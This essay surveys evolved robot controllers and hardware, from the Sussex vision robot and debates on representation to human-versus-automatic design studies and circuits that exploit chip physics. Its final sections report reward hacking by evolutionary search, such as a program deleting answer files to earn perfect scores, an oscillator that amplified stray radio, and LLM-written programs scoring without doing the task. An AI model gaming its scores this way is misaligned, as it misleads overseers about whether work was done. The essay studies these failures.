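Cliff and Noble go further, arguing that simple evolved vision systems, including the Sussex robot's, contain no representations of the things they respond to. Most computer vision programs of the time built an internal model of the scene and then reasoned about the model. Cliff and Noble knew of no analysis that had found anything like this in an evolved visual robot.

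Cliff and Noble's argument relies on a test proposed by Inman Harvey, in which representation always involves four elements: something (P) is used by someone (Q) to represent something (R) to someone (S). Writers of English use the letters "mast" to represent part of a ship to English readers, while writers of Serbo-Croat use the same letters to represent fat to Serbo-Croat readers. In the robot, P might be the combination of a bright patch 2 and a dark patch 1, and R might be the triangle. Researchers can use that combination to represent the triangle to one another. But for the representation to be the robot's own, some part of the robot has to read it. Cliff and Noble object that this puts a smaller agent inside the robot, whose understanding would also need explaining.

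They add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. In their view, nothing in these robots can misrepresent the world, because a pattern of activity isn't a claim that could be false. Only an observer who says what the pattern stands for can be mistaken.

Cliff and Noble use two robots to show how easily observers assume too much. Each robot has two light sensors and two driven wheels. One turns towards a lamp and speeds up, and the other turns away and slows down. Each sensor drives one wheel through an amplifier, and the robots differ only in which sensor goes to which wheel. An engineer who didn't know this might suppose that both robots compare their sensor readings with stored values, but the wiring explains their behaviour without any. Cliff and Noble expect that researchers who completely understand an evolved system will likewise stop describing it in terms of representations.

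Their claim about error is open to challenge. When the Sussex robot sets off towards the rectangle, it makes an error by the standard used to select its controller. In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and other philosophers developed a theory that a signal's content depends on what it had to indicate for selection to favour it. On that theory, the combination that makes the robot drive means something like "the triangle is this way", because driving in response to it usually led to the triangle. The signal is therefore false when it sends the robot towards the rectangle. The theory doesn't need a small agent to read the signal, since the motor units use it simply by responding.

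This reply may define knowledge too broadly, however. Cliff and Noble point out that a fly's eyes, nerves, wings and body shape all contribute to how it chases other flies. If every part that selection has fitted to its job counts as knowledge, calling something knowledge explains very little. A stricter definition would require that a representation can stand in for something no longer in view. The published analysis of the Sussex controller describes no such representation, since the robot turns whenever both patches are dark, whatever it saw before.

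Kato and Floreano's retina comes closer to meeting the requirement. After examining a shape, it sometimes drifted away and kept giving the same answer, which its recurrent links maintained. Kato and Floreano still denied that this was a representation, arguing that these links connect only the outputs and do not encode the sensory input as a conventional vision system would. But a network that still outputs "square" with no square in view has stored a result that can be wrong, and that is hard to distinguish from a very small representation.

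Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, argues that many cases lie between agents that only react and agents that rely fully on representations. For example, an agent's internal state can record what it has been doing, and so indirectly carry information about its surroundings. A range of cases describes the evolved robots better than a division into two types. The Sussex controller, as analysed, is close to purely reactive, and the retina whose answer persists is somewhat less so.

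Cliff and Noble themselves ask whether researchers who doubted representations had simply been reluctant to find any. They also concede that arguments on both sides are unsound until people agree on a test for representations. Still, the word can mislead. Someone told only that the Sussex robot "represents triangles" would expect it to approach an upside-down triangle, but judging by its circuit, it probably would not.

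## What it means to say that no human designer would have thought of it

People sometimes say that no human designer would have thought of an evolved design like the Sussex controller. They may mean that it surprised the researchers running the search, that it differs from what designers usually produce, or that no human could have conceived it. These are separate claims, but people often use evidence for one to support another.

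### What each claim would need

Surprise is the easiest to establish because it is a fact about particular people. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary search, Lehman, Clune and colleagues define it as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. The best evidence would be a prediction written down before the run. Without one, we depend on what the researchers remember expecting. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, and ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who missed what now looks obvious. That is a fair request, but researchers may also remember being more surprised than they were, because surprise makes a better story.

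Supporting a claim about what designers usually do requires a record of what they do with the same problem. One could survey published designs or, better, give several designers the same task and parts and see whether any of them finds the solution. The result will depend on who the designers are, because a method that looks strange to a specialist in three-dimensional vision may be routine for someone who builds insect-like robots.

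The claim that no human could have conceived a design is literally false, since a person could type out any genotype a computer can store. It is worth discussing only if it means that nobody would find the design with realistic time and tools. A single counterexample refutes this, and failures support it only weakly. If a fraction p of designers would find the solution, the chance that n designers working independently all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight designers, this chance stays above 5% until p reaches 31%, so eight failures are compatible with almost a third of designers being able to find the solution. It would take 299 failures to lower this limit on p to 1%. Decades of failed attempts by many experts, as with some of the conjectures that AI systems have recently proved, are much better evidence that a solution is hard for people to find.

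### How the Sussex robot fares

In their abstract, Harvey and colleagues express surprise at how well some controllers, such as the one that followed a moving cylinder, coped with more general versions of the tasks they had evolved for, rather than at the two-patch solution. The group had deliberately chosen very simple vision, so they hoped a few patches would be enough. They may not have foreseen the use of the triangle's sloping edge, but there is no written prediction to compare it with.

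The evidence that the robot departs from usual practice is much stronger. The dominant approach to computer vision at the time came from David Marr, whose 1982 book described vision as a series of stages in which a program finds changes of brightness in an image, works out the depth and orientation of visible surfaces, and builds a three-dimensional model to match against stored shapes. The Sussex controller has none of these stages. Cliff and Noble explain that engineers divide problems into modules like these because it works, and that this success makes it "difficult to conceive of alternatives". They also had little doubt that conventional methods could solve all the tasks that researchers had given to evolved visual robots, so only the robot's method was unusual.

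A human designer could probably have thought of the controller's rule, because there are few to consider. If each patch is treated as either bright or dark, there are four combinations, and the robot can either drive or turn for each one, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Two of these ignore the camera and four use only one patch, leaving ten that use both. The Sussex rule, one of the ten, is to drive only when patch 2 is bright and patch 1 is dark. A designer could try all ten in an afternoon of simulation. The patches also need suitable positions, but someone who noticed that the triangle's sides slope and the rectangle's don't would have a good reason to put one patch higher than the other.

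This argument relies on hindsight. It assumes that two patches are enough and that driving and turning are the only movements worth considering, and nobody knew either of these things before the run. It therefore shows that a person could have found the solution, but not that anyone would have.

The Sussex group argued for evolution on grounds of effort. In *Evolving Visually Guided Robots*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1993) predicted that artificial evolution would probably replace hand design. That prediction could come true even if people could have thought of every evolved design given enough time.

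### Simple visual machines that people designed

Designers had been making machines like this for decades. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two small "tortoises", each with one light sensor, one touch sensor and a circuit that used two vacuum tubes. The light sensor pointed the same way as the front wheel. In the dark, the wheel and sensor kept turning, so the sensor scanned the room. When it detected a light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove towards it. The evolved controller for the narrow white target used patch 1 in a similar way.

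In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg used thought experiments to explore machines whose sensors connect almost directly to their motors. Cliff and Noble's pair of light-sensing robots follow one of his examples, and other people have since built such vehicles. Braitenberg argued that it is easier to invent a machine like this than to work out its wiring by watching it. If he was right, a machine that baffles an observer may still have been easy to design, so the difficulty of analysing an evolved controller is poor evidence that a person could not have invented it.

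Polly, a robot that Ian Horswill built at MIT in the early 1990s, is the closest comparison in date and purpose. It gave visitors simple tours of a laboratory floor, using images of only 64 by 48 pixels. The carpet looked plain at that resolution, so Polly could treat any texture as an obstacle. Obstacles stand on the floor, so those lower in the image are nearer. This let Polly steer towards the side with more clear carpet without building a model of the scene. The method would have failed on a boldly patterned carpet, and Horswill knew this because he had worked out which facts about the building allowed a simple cue to replace a more general calculation.

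Horswill was therefore looking for sufficient cues by reasoning at about the time the Sussex group was looking for them by evolution. These machines show that some human designers thought in this way, and the two-patch robot would have looked much less foreign to those designers than it did to followers of Marr. But none of the machines distinguished triangles from rectangles, so they are not evidence that anyone had already thought of the Sussex circuit.

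### Selection bias in collected surprises

A single robot is little evidence of how often evolution does something unexpected. Lehman and colleagues' collection has many more cases, but it can't be used to estimate a rate either. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in the field, and nobody had any reason to submit a run that went as expected. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection.

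Ninety good stories could come from 900 runs if one run in ten produces one, or from 90,000 runs if one in a thousand does. The collection is compatible with both rates, since 90,000 runs is not an implausible number for a whole field over several decades. Lehman and colleagues write that their anecdotes show "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice". The cases come from more than 50 researchers, which is good evidence for "widespread" but no evidence for "common", if that means a large share of runs.

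But researchers often leave surprises out of their papers. They regard an unexpected result as a nuisance, fix the bug that caused it and run the experiment again. The ordinary literature therefore probably contains too few surprises and the collection too many. A laboratory could measure how often surprises occur by recording a prediction before each run and publishing every outcome.

### People and a computer place one-pixel cameras

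Comparing human and automatic designs for the same task avoids some of these problems. In *Solving Vision Tasks with Simple Photoreceptors Instead of Cameras* (2024), Atanov, Fu and colleagues did this for sensors much like the Sussex patches. Each sensor, which they call a photoreceptor, measures the average colour across its field of view, like a one-pixel camera. A design specifies where each sensor sits on the robot's body, which way it points and how wide its view is. Some designs use small grids of these sensors instead of single ones.

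The researchers compared sensor placements chosen at random, by human intuition, and by a computer optimiser. The optimiser used a form of reinforcement learning, not evolution. It drew sensor placements from a bell-shaped distribution, trained a network to control robots with those placements, and shifted the distribution towards placements that earned more reward.

In one task, a robot had to find a green ball in a simulated copy of a real house. Eight people each made a design using an interactive 3D picture of the robot. In another task, a simulated two-legged walker had to stand or walk. People sketched sensor placements on a picture of the walker, and the researchers adjusted the model until it matched what each person intended. Six people designed sensors for the walker in the preprint and ten in the published version, *How Far Can a 1-Pixel Camera Go*.

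The human designs varied widely in quality. The best did well, and the best computed design was among the top in every comparison but not always first. These results are evidence against the idea that the computer had found something that people could not. The comparison also somewhat favours the computer, because it sets the best of several optimised designs against each person's only attempt. The people worked from intuition, and the survey as described gave them no scores to learn from, while the optimiser's control network was trained for 153 million simulated steps in the house before the sensors began to move.

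In the published examples for the green-ball task, three human designs led to success rates of 29.7%, 20.7% and 28.4%, and optimisation raised another design from 34% to 41%. These figures may not be directly comparable, however. The optimised design already beat all three human ones at its random starting point, perhaps because it had more sensors.

A cleaner comparison used an ordinary 128-by-128-pixel camera. The researchers compared the camera position that people had chosen as the default in a widely used simulator with one that their optimiser found.

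| Camera position | Reaching a known location (score for success and directness) | Finding the green ball (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| No camera | 0.445 | 11.9% |
| Default, chosen by people | 0.447 | 36.3% |
| Optimised | 0.518 | 40.5% |

On the first task, a robot with the default camera did almost no better than a blind robot, which still knew its own position and the location it had to reach. A whole field had accepted that camera placement as sensible, yet performance could improve a good deal just by moving this familiar device to a better position.

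Atanov and colleagues describe their best photoreceptor layouts as irregular and hard to understand intuitively. A person would probably not have drawn them, but the irregularity may not be why they work. The optimiser began from random layouts and could get stuck near its starting point. With two sensors on the walker, two starts led to rewards of 375 and 562 out of a possible 1,000. The researchers also took one layout optimised for reaching a known location and, for each kind of setting in turn, kept its optimised values and reset the rest to their starting values. The sensors' height and upward or downward tilt mattered most. Some of the odd-looking details in the other settings may be left over from the random start, much as an unused third patch could persist in the Sussex genotype.

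### Experts against automatic design for robot swarms

In the one-pixel study, people chose only the sensors. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) compared how well people and automatic methods design whole controllers. The controllers were for swarms of twenty small wheeled robots, all running the same program. Such swarms are hard to design for because the goal describes what the group should do, but the designer can only write rules for the individual robot.

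Five doctoral students, with about two years' experience of swarm robotics, each invented a task without knowing which design methods the study would compare. The tasks included gathering in a shelter with one open side and spreading out to cover an arena while avoiding three black circles. Each student then designed controllers for two of the other students' tasks. For one task they could write any program they liked, and for the other they had to combine twelve ready-made modules. Six modules were behaviours, such as moving towards a light, and six were conditions for switching between behaviours, such as reaching a black floor.

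| Designer | What it could build |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted expert | Any program |
| Restricted expert | Up to four behaviours at a time, with switching rules, from the twelve modules |
| EvoStick (evolutionary search) | A neural network with 50 adjustable numbers |
| Vanilla (automatic search) | The same designs as the restricted expert |
| Chocolate (improved automatic search) | The same designs as the restricted expert |

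The experts had four hours per task. Each automatic method had 200,000 simulated trials, which took EvoStick and Vanilla about two hours and twenty minutes on a cluster of 400 processor cores. EvoStick tested 100 networks ten times each per generation, so it could run for about 200 generations. Nobody could test a design on the real robots before the final assessment, when each controller had ten runs.

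Across the five tasks, the restricted experts did best, followed by Vanilla. Both did significantly better than EvoStick and the unrestricted experts. EvoStick was the only method that evolved neural networks, the kind of controller the Sussex group used, and it did not beat even the unrestricted experts overall. On three tasks, its networks transferred worst from simulation to real robots. On another, where the robots had to form a connected network over as large an area as possible, EvoStick was one of the two best methods.

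Francesca and colleagues then introduced Chocolate, which used the same modules as Vanilla but searched more effectively. Vanilla drew random designs and gradually eliminated the poor ones. Chocolate repeated this in rounds, choosing each new set of designs from those similar to the previous round's survivors. This makes it an evolutionary search in a broad sense, although it does not evolve neural networks. In a second set of runs, Chocolate significantly outperformed both Vanilla and the restricted experts across the five tasks combined. The two studies included a total of 350 runs with the real swarm.

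Chocolate won on physical robots, in tasks that nobody had tailored to it. But it used the same human-written modules as the restricted experts, who could have entered any of its controllers through the same interface. Chocolate was better at finding good combinations of these modules, which doesn't mean it could conceive of things that people cannot.

The study included few human designs, with only one controller per task from each human method. Running each controller ten times gives good evidence about that controller but little about what other experts would have made. Four hours is also a short time for such a problem, although the automatic methods took even less.

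The students did better with twelve modules than with complete freedom, which surprised both them and the rest of the team. Francesca and colleagues suggest that the restriction helped because a less flexible design is less able to fit details of the simulator that differ from reality. Experts can fail to foresee the outcome of their own design work, so surprise at an evolved result is not a sign that no human could have thought of it.

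### How much of the novelty comes from evolution

Chocolate beat Vanilla by building on its earlier successes, but doing so does not always help as much. In some recent systems, a language model mutates programs. It reads one that has scored well and writes a changed version, an automatic test scores the result, and the cycle repeats. The obvious control is to ask the same model for a new program each time, showing it only the task description, and keep the best one. If that works as well, the evolutionary part adds little.

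Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, made this comparison on five tasks, including scheduling database transactions and packing circles into a square. They analysed 600 runs of 200 steps each, using three evolutionary methods, and drew 8,000 independent programs per task as the control. Their main point is that the methods should be compared by the number of tokens they use, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Researchers usually give both sides the same number of attempts, but an evolutionary attempt uses more tokens because the model has to read earlier programs first. An evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000, a ratio of nearly six on average.

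With equal numbers of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and very slightly lower in one of those 12. It was 23% to 28% higher in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good program keeps improving the results on this problem, while on the others a new attempt is almost as good.

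Correcting for tokens explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. Averaged over the 15 combinations, evolution's lead was about 9% with equal numbers of attempts and 7% with equal tokens. The largest change came from disqualifying programs that scored highly without doing the task. Those programs had given one method a fivefold lead. The comparison covers only about the first fifth of the evolutionary runs' data, because the independent samples ran out. Evolution was still improving at that point and sampling had nearly levelled off, so the researchers treat the leads they report as minimums.

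Repeating a search can also change the result. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examine the common practice of judging an evolutionary method by one run, or at most a few. They compared three methods for every number of runs up to 40 and every length up to 200 steps, calculating the expected best score for each combination. The ranking often depended on the number and length of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, the method that ranked last with one run ranked first with 40. Long runs were sometimes wasteful, and one method did best on transaction scheduling with runs of only about 40 steps. The paper mainly compares evolutionary methods with each other, so it does not settle whether evolution beats independent sampling.

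The number of runs affects how to read a remarkable result, because the best of many runs looks better than a typical one even if the method is the same. If each run has a 5% chance of producing something remarkable, forty runs have an 87% chance of producing at least one such result. A reader who sees only the remarkable run cannot tell whether it was the only run or one of forty.

Neither paper measured how original the programs were, and a program's score doesn't show whether it is original. The findings also don't transfer directly to Sussex, because a language model has learned from code that people wrote, so even its independent attempts start from human knowledge. An independent attempt at Sussex would have been a random string, and even full runs that started from random strings had made little progress.

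Selection probably contributed much more in the triangle run, but how much more is unknown. That run began with a population that could already find a white target. In about the same time, the group could have tested an equal number of separate mutants of that population on the triangle task, with no selection between them. If one of them had chosen the triangle as reliably as the evolved controller, the success would be due mostly to the starting population and the parts the group had supplied.

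## Solutions that depend on accidents of the test or the hardware

Some of the Sussex group's evolved controllers also came to depend on things the group had supplied by accident, including random noise from a faulty touch input and spots of light reflected on the walls. These are incidental features, meaning properties of the test setting, simulation or hardware that the designer did not intend the solution to use.

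### Why unplanned dependence is possible

Evolutionary search selects candidates only by their score, so they can evolve to use any regularity in the test that reliably raises that score. The designer knows only some of the many regularities in a laboratory, chip or simulator, so an evolved solution may depend on one the designer never considered.

Jakobi gives a version of this argument for simulators. The programmer carefully models some of the robot's interactions with its surroundings, which Jakobi calls the base set, and must fill in the rest of the simulated world with arbitrary values and processes. A controller that depends only on the base set, and tolerates small errors in it, should work on the real robot. A controller will probably fail if it depends on the arbitrary parts, because they correspond to nothing in reality.

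The argument shows that such dependence is possible, but only experiments can show how common it is. The feature must be present in nearly every trial, the candidate must have some way of responding to it, and a series of small improvements must lead to its use before the population settles on a more ordinary solution. Dependence on an unlisted feature doesn't always cause trouble, and people may never notice it if the feature is present wherever they use the system.

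### Noise and stray light on the Sussex gantry

The software error that disabled the robot's touch sensors also made one of the touch inputs, unit 5, produce random values between 0 and 0.25. In the controller that followed the white cylinder, unit 5 fed two linked feedback loops, which turned the robot on the spot when both patches were dark. Harvey and colleagues call the result "a tightly self-regulating system".

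Every unit had some built-in noise, which added at most 0.1 to its input. The unit halved that, so an idle unit could put out no more than 0.05. Unit 5 could put out five times as much when the robot faced a dark wall and the patches supplied almost nothing.

Correcting the error might have stopped the robot from turning, and so from searching for the target, but the group does not report trying it. Unit 5 is also part of the turning circuit of the robot that chose the triangle. That robot descended from the same staged run, so it may have used the noise too, unless the group had fixed the software by then.

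The noise was present in every trial, so depending on it did no harm, but stray light was less dependable. Some of the other controllers evolved on the narrow target relied heavily on things in the arena besides the target. When the group started them from new positions, or replaced the target with the moving cylinder, they tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls. During evolution they had always started from the same corner, with the target in the same place, so the spots could have been useful landmarks.

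Even the best controller used other things visible in the arena, which helped it fix on the target quickly in the task it had evolved for. Unlike the light-chasers, it could also work without these cues.

Controllers that had evolved at night had the reverse problem and worked badly by day. This did not surprise the group, because each candidate's test lasted perhaps three minutes, and daylight hardly changes in that time. The two bolts in the camera's view could have caused a similar problem. A controller could in principle have used their fixed headings as a compass, though the group does not report that any did.

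### Simulations with the wrong amount of noise

A simulator has no stray light unless someone programs it in, but it can still differ from reality in ways that affect a controller. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) studied one such difference, the amount of random noise. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on a real robot.

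The researchers built a simulator of the Khepera, the small wheeled robot in Nolfi's cylinder experiment, from measurements of a real one. They evolved controllers for two tasks: moving around an arena without hitting anything, and driving to a desk lamp. For each task they made five runs without noise, five with noise as strong as they had measured on the real robot, and five with twice that much. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot. Each controller received two marks out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. These are the averages:

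| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best match on both tasks. Jakobi and colleagues assigned the marks by their own judgement, and each average covers only five controllers, so the smaller differences mean little. The individual failures are more informative because the researchers worked out what caused them.

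One controller that had evolved without noise steered the simulated robot around the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The simulated robot reacted identically whenever it was in the same situation, so it could repeat its circuit forever. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it could not settle into the circuit, and it ran into things because its network was blind on one side.

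Another controller had evolved with double noise and depended on it. In simulation it drove to the lamp by a nearly ideal route, though unsteadily. It was useless on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and occasionally backed away into the rear wall.

This controller used a light sensor on each side of the robot, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were barely lit. The network divided their readings into coarse bands, and in weak noise both readings never left the lowest band at the same time, so the wheels never drove the robot forward. The doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings up at once, and the robot moved forward.

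An example with invented figures illustrates how much difference doubling the noise could make. Suppose each reading is two standard deviations of the real noise below the next band, and the noise in the two sensors is independent. Real noise then lifts a given reading into that band 2.3% of the time, and both together 0.05% of the time, or about once every three minutes at ten readings a second. With double the noise, the next band is only one standard deviation away, and the percentages rise to 16% and 2.5%. Both readings would then cross together about once every four seconds, or five times in a 20-second trial.

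Jakobi and colleagues describe only this controller as totally useless. The other four lamp-seekers that evolved with double noise scored 6 or 7 for how well their simulated and real behaviour matched. During the project, the researchers never saw a real robot behave completely unlike its simulation. However, they had carefully simulated a simple robot, and they expected the method to become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex.

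### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Chip designers work hard to make many of a chip's physical properties irrelevant. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson, who also worked at Sussex, deliberately left evolution free to use these properties. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a computer can change by rewriting the chip's memory.

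The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 by 64 cells. Each cell can take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a logical operation such as AND, and pass the result on. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. A genotype of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A designer would normally time the incoming wave with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided none of these. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts about a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task would be impossible.

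Each of the 50 candidates in a generation ran on the real chip for five seconds, during which it received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to correct this measurement because the equipment read a 1 kHz wave about 0.7% higher than an otherwise identical 10 kHz wave. Without the correction, a circuit that just copied its input to its output earned a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits.

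The experiment ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time.

The chip's makers intended each cell to work as a logic gate, with an output that is either high or low. Physically, a cell is a small group of transistors that amplify so strongly that their output normally goes to one extreme or the other. Digital designers keep the output at these extremes by controlling feedback and giving signals time to settle. The evolved circuit had many uncontrolled feedback loops. At intermediate stages of evolution, the best circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

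To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every connection that could lead to the output, which left about half of the cells. A program then held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each one constant if performance did not fall. Holding any of the remaining 32 cells constant made the circuit worse.

Some of the 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of those near the top left corner constant had only a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay. Holding the logic unit of another, at the bottom right, constant severely damaged performance, even though that unit's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis showed that they lie on or next to the paths of signals whose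 exact delays matter, and that they fine-tune those delays.

The source of the timing is still not fully understood. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attribute it to a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, the unintended ability of wiring and components to store charge. Later tests showed that the circuit responds to the length of each high input pulse within 200 billionths of a second of its end, though no one could detect any activity in the circuit during the pulse. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could do the task.

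The circuit was sensitive to temperature because it could measure time only through the delays and capacitances inside the chip, which change with temperature. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, centred on about 31°C. At that temperature, its output was steady for any frequency above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin for both tones. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the fast tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When the chip cooled to 23.5°C with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the slow tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

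Thompson's evolved circuit also depended on where on the chip it ran. When he moved the final population to a different 10 by 10 region, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

Whether this counts as incidental depends on whose intentions matter. The chip's makers did not intend anyone to use its stray physical effects. Thompson wanted evolution to use whatever it could, but he did not choose these particular effects and could not say exactly what they were.

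Circuits evolved on modern chips can also depend on the individual chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-made oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, onto four chips of one model. Its frequency ranged from 9.4 to 9.9 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. They then evolved a different oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It produced no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third.

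Heating the circuit's original chip to 62°C raised the output frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, though it recovered when the chip cooled. This was only one evolved circuit, and it may have been unusually fragile, since its frequency was unsteady even under normal conditions. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a tone discriminator that evolved on a chip from the same family, so Thompson's task is also possible on such hardware.

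Varying the conditions during evolution can reduce this dependence. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues did this in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), evolving circuits to work in several areas of a chip.

### An oscillator that worked as a radio

Layzell also tried to evolve 25 kHz oscillators without the capacitors that normally set their frequency. A computer formed each circuit by opening and closing electronic switches between ten transistors on a board.

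A random network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate, and runs that rewarded only oscillation had made no progress. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise. Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from its surroundings, and excluded the obvious one, the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply, by rewarding frequency only above 60 Hz.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Each test sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good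 score.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose and stayed high when someone brought a hand close, and it fell if the person was earthed.

The real oscillators also depended on accidental details of their parts and surroundings. Replacing their transistors with others of the same type could change the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reset the switches, whether or not the iron was on, but only if it set them in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the order left some electrical charge in the circuit. In earlier experiments, circuits had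 used the oscilloscope as part of their wiring, and they stopped working when Layzell disconnected it.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance which outside signals can affect a circuit. That seems right for new kinds of sensor, since a circuit can't receive radio waves in a simulation that doesn't include them. But a controller can still use the specified signals in ways the programmer didn't expect. Jakobi and colleagues set the noise level in their simulator, and a controller came to depend on that noise in a way they had not planned.

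### Doing the task and only appearing to do it

Thompson's circuit used an incidental feature to tell the two tones apart, and it worked as long as the temperature stayed in range. The radio was supposed to generate a signal, but it only appeared to do so. It was amplifying signals from the computers in the room.

Removing the incidental feature would not distinguish the radio from the real oscillators. Switching off the computers would presumably have stopped the radio's signal, but disconnecting the oscilloscope also stopped circuits that had been working. One has to check whether the circuit produced the intended result while its score was high. An oscilloscope showed a stable signal at the right frequency for the ten real oscillators but a weak and erratic one for the radio, so the radio's high score was a case of reward hacking.

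Whether a controller has solved its task can also depend on how the task is stated. The Sussex controllers that chased spots of light had evolved the ability to reach one target from one corner of the arena. If the task was to find a white target wherever it might be, they only appeared to do it. Their scores during evolution would have been the same under either description, because the target and the starting corner never changed.

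## When an unexpected solution exploits a flaw in the score

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score's designer meant it to measure, as Layzell's radio did. Because this definition depends on the designer's intent, the score alone can't show whether a solution is reward hacking. A more practical test is to tell the designer how the solution works, including when it fails and what else it affects, and ask whether they would still accept it.

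Whether a solution is valid or exploits a flaw in the score does not depend on how surprising it is. A researcher may accept a solution that astonished them, or reject an exploit they half expected. But they make this judgement after seeing the result, and if the result is publishable, they have a reason to be lenient. The judgement is more credible if they wrote down beforehand what would count as failure.

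### Exploits and valid surprises in evolutionary search

Lehman and colleagues built their collection from first-hand accounts, and the people whose accounts were chosen became co-authors. They sorted the 32 stories into four categories: scores that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs in software or hardware, solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations, and results that resembled biology. Most stories in the first two categories fail the acceptance test. In one exception, a bug had disabled the main motor of a simulated robot arm. The arm still reached its target by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round.

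In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together, scoring each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a uniform tower falls by pivoting at its base, its centre moves sideways by half its height. A 4-metre tower therefore covers 2 metres, as far as a creature that walks at 0.2 metres per second for ten seconds. Some creatures went further by somersaulting. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

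Software tests can have similar gaps. GenProg evolves repairs to faulty programs and scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, researchers tested whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers to be out of order. The researchers could have caught this by also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input. In another experiment, researchers scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the comparison, it and the other candidates then got perfect scores.

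A suspiciously good score can reflect a good solution or a flaw in the score. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They created forces too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Babak Hodjat was also suspicious of some evolved solutions to a multiplexer problem because they seemed to have too few rules to work. In this problem, a program must pass on the right one of several input signals. Hodjat's team tested one of the small solutions on every possible input, expecting to expose a bug, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. It is valid on this system but might fail on one that used a different order.

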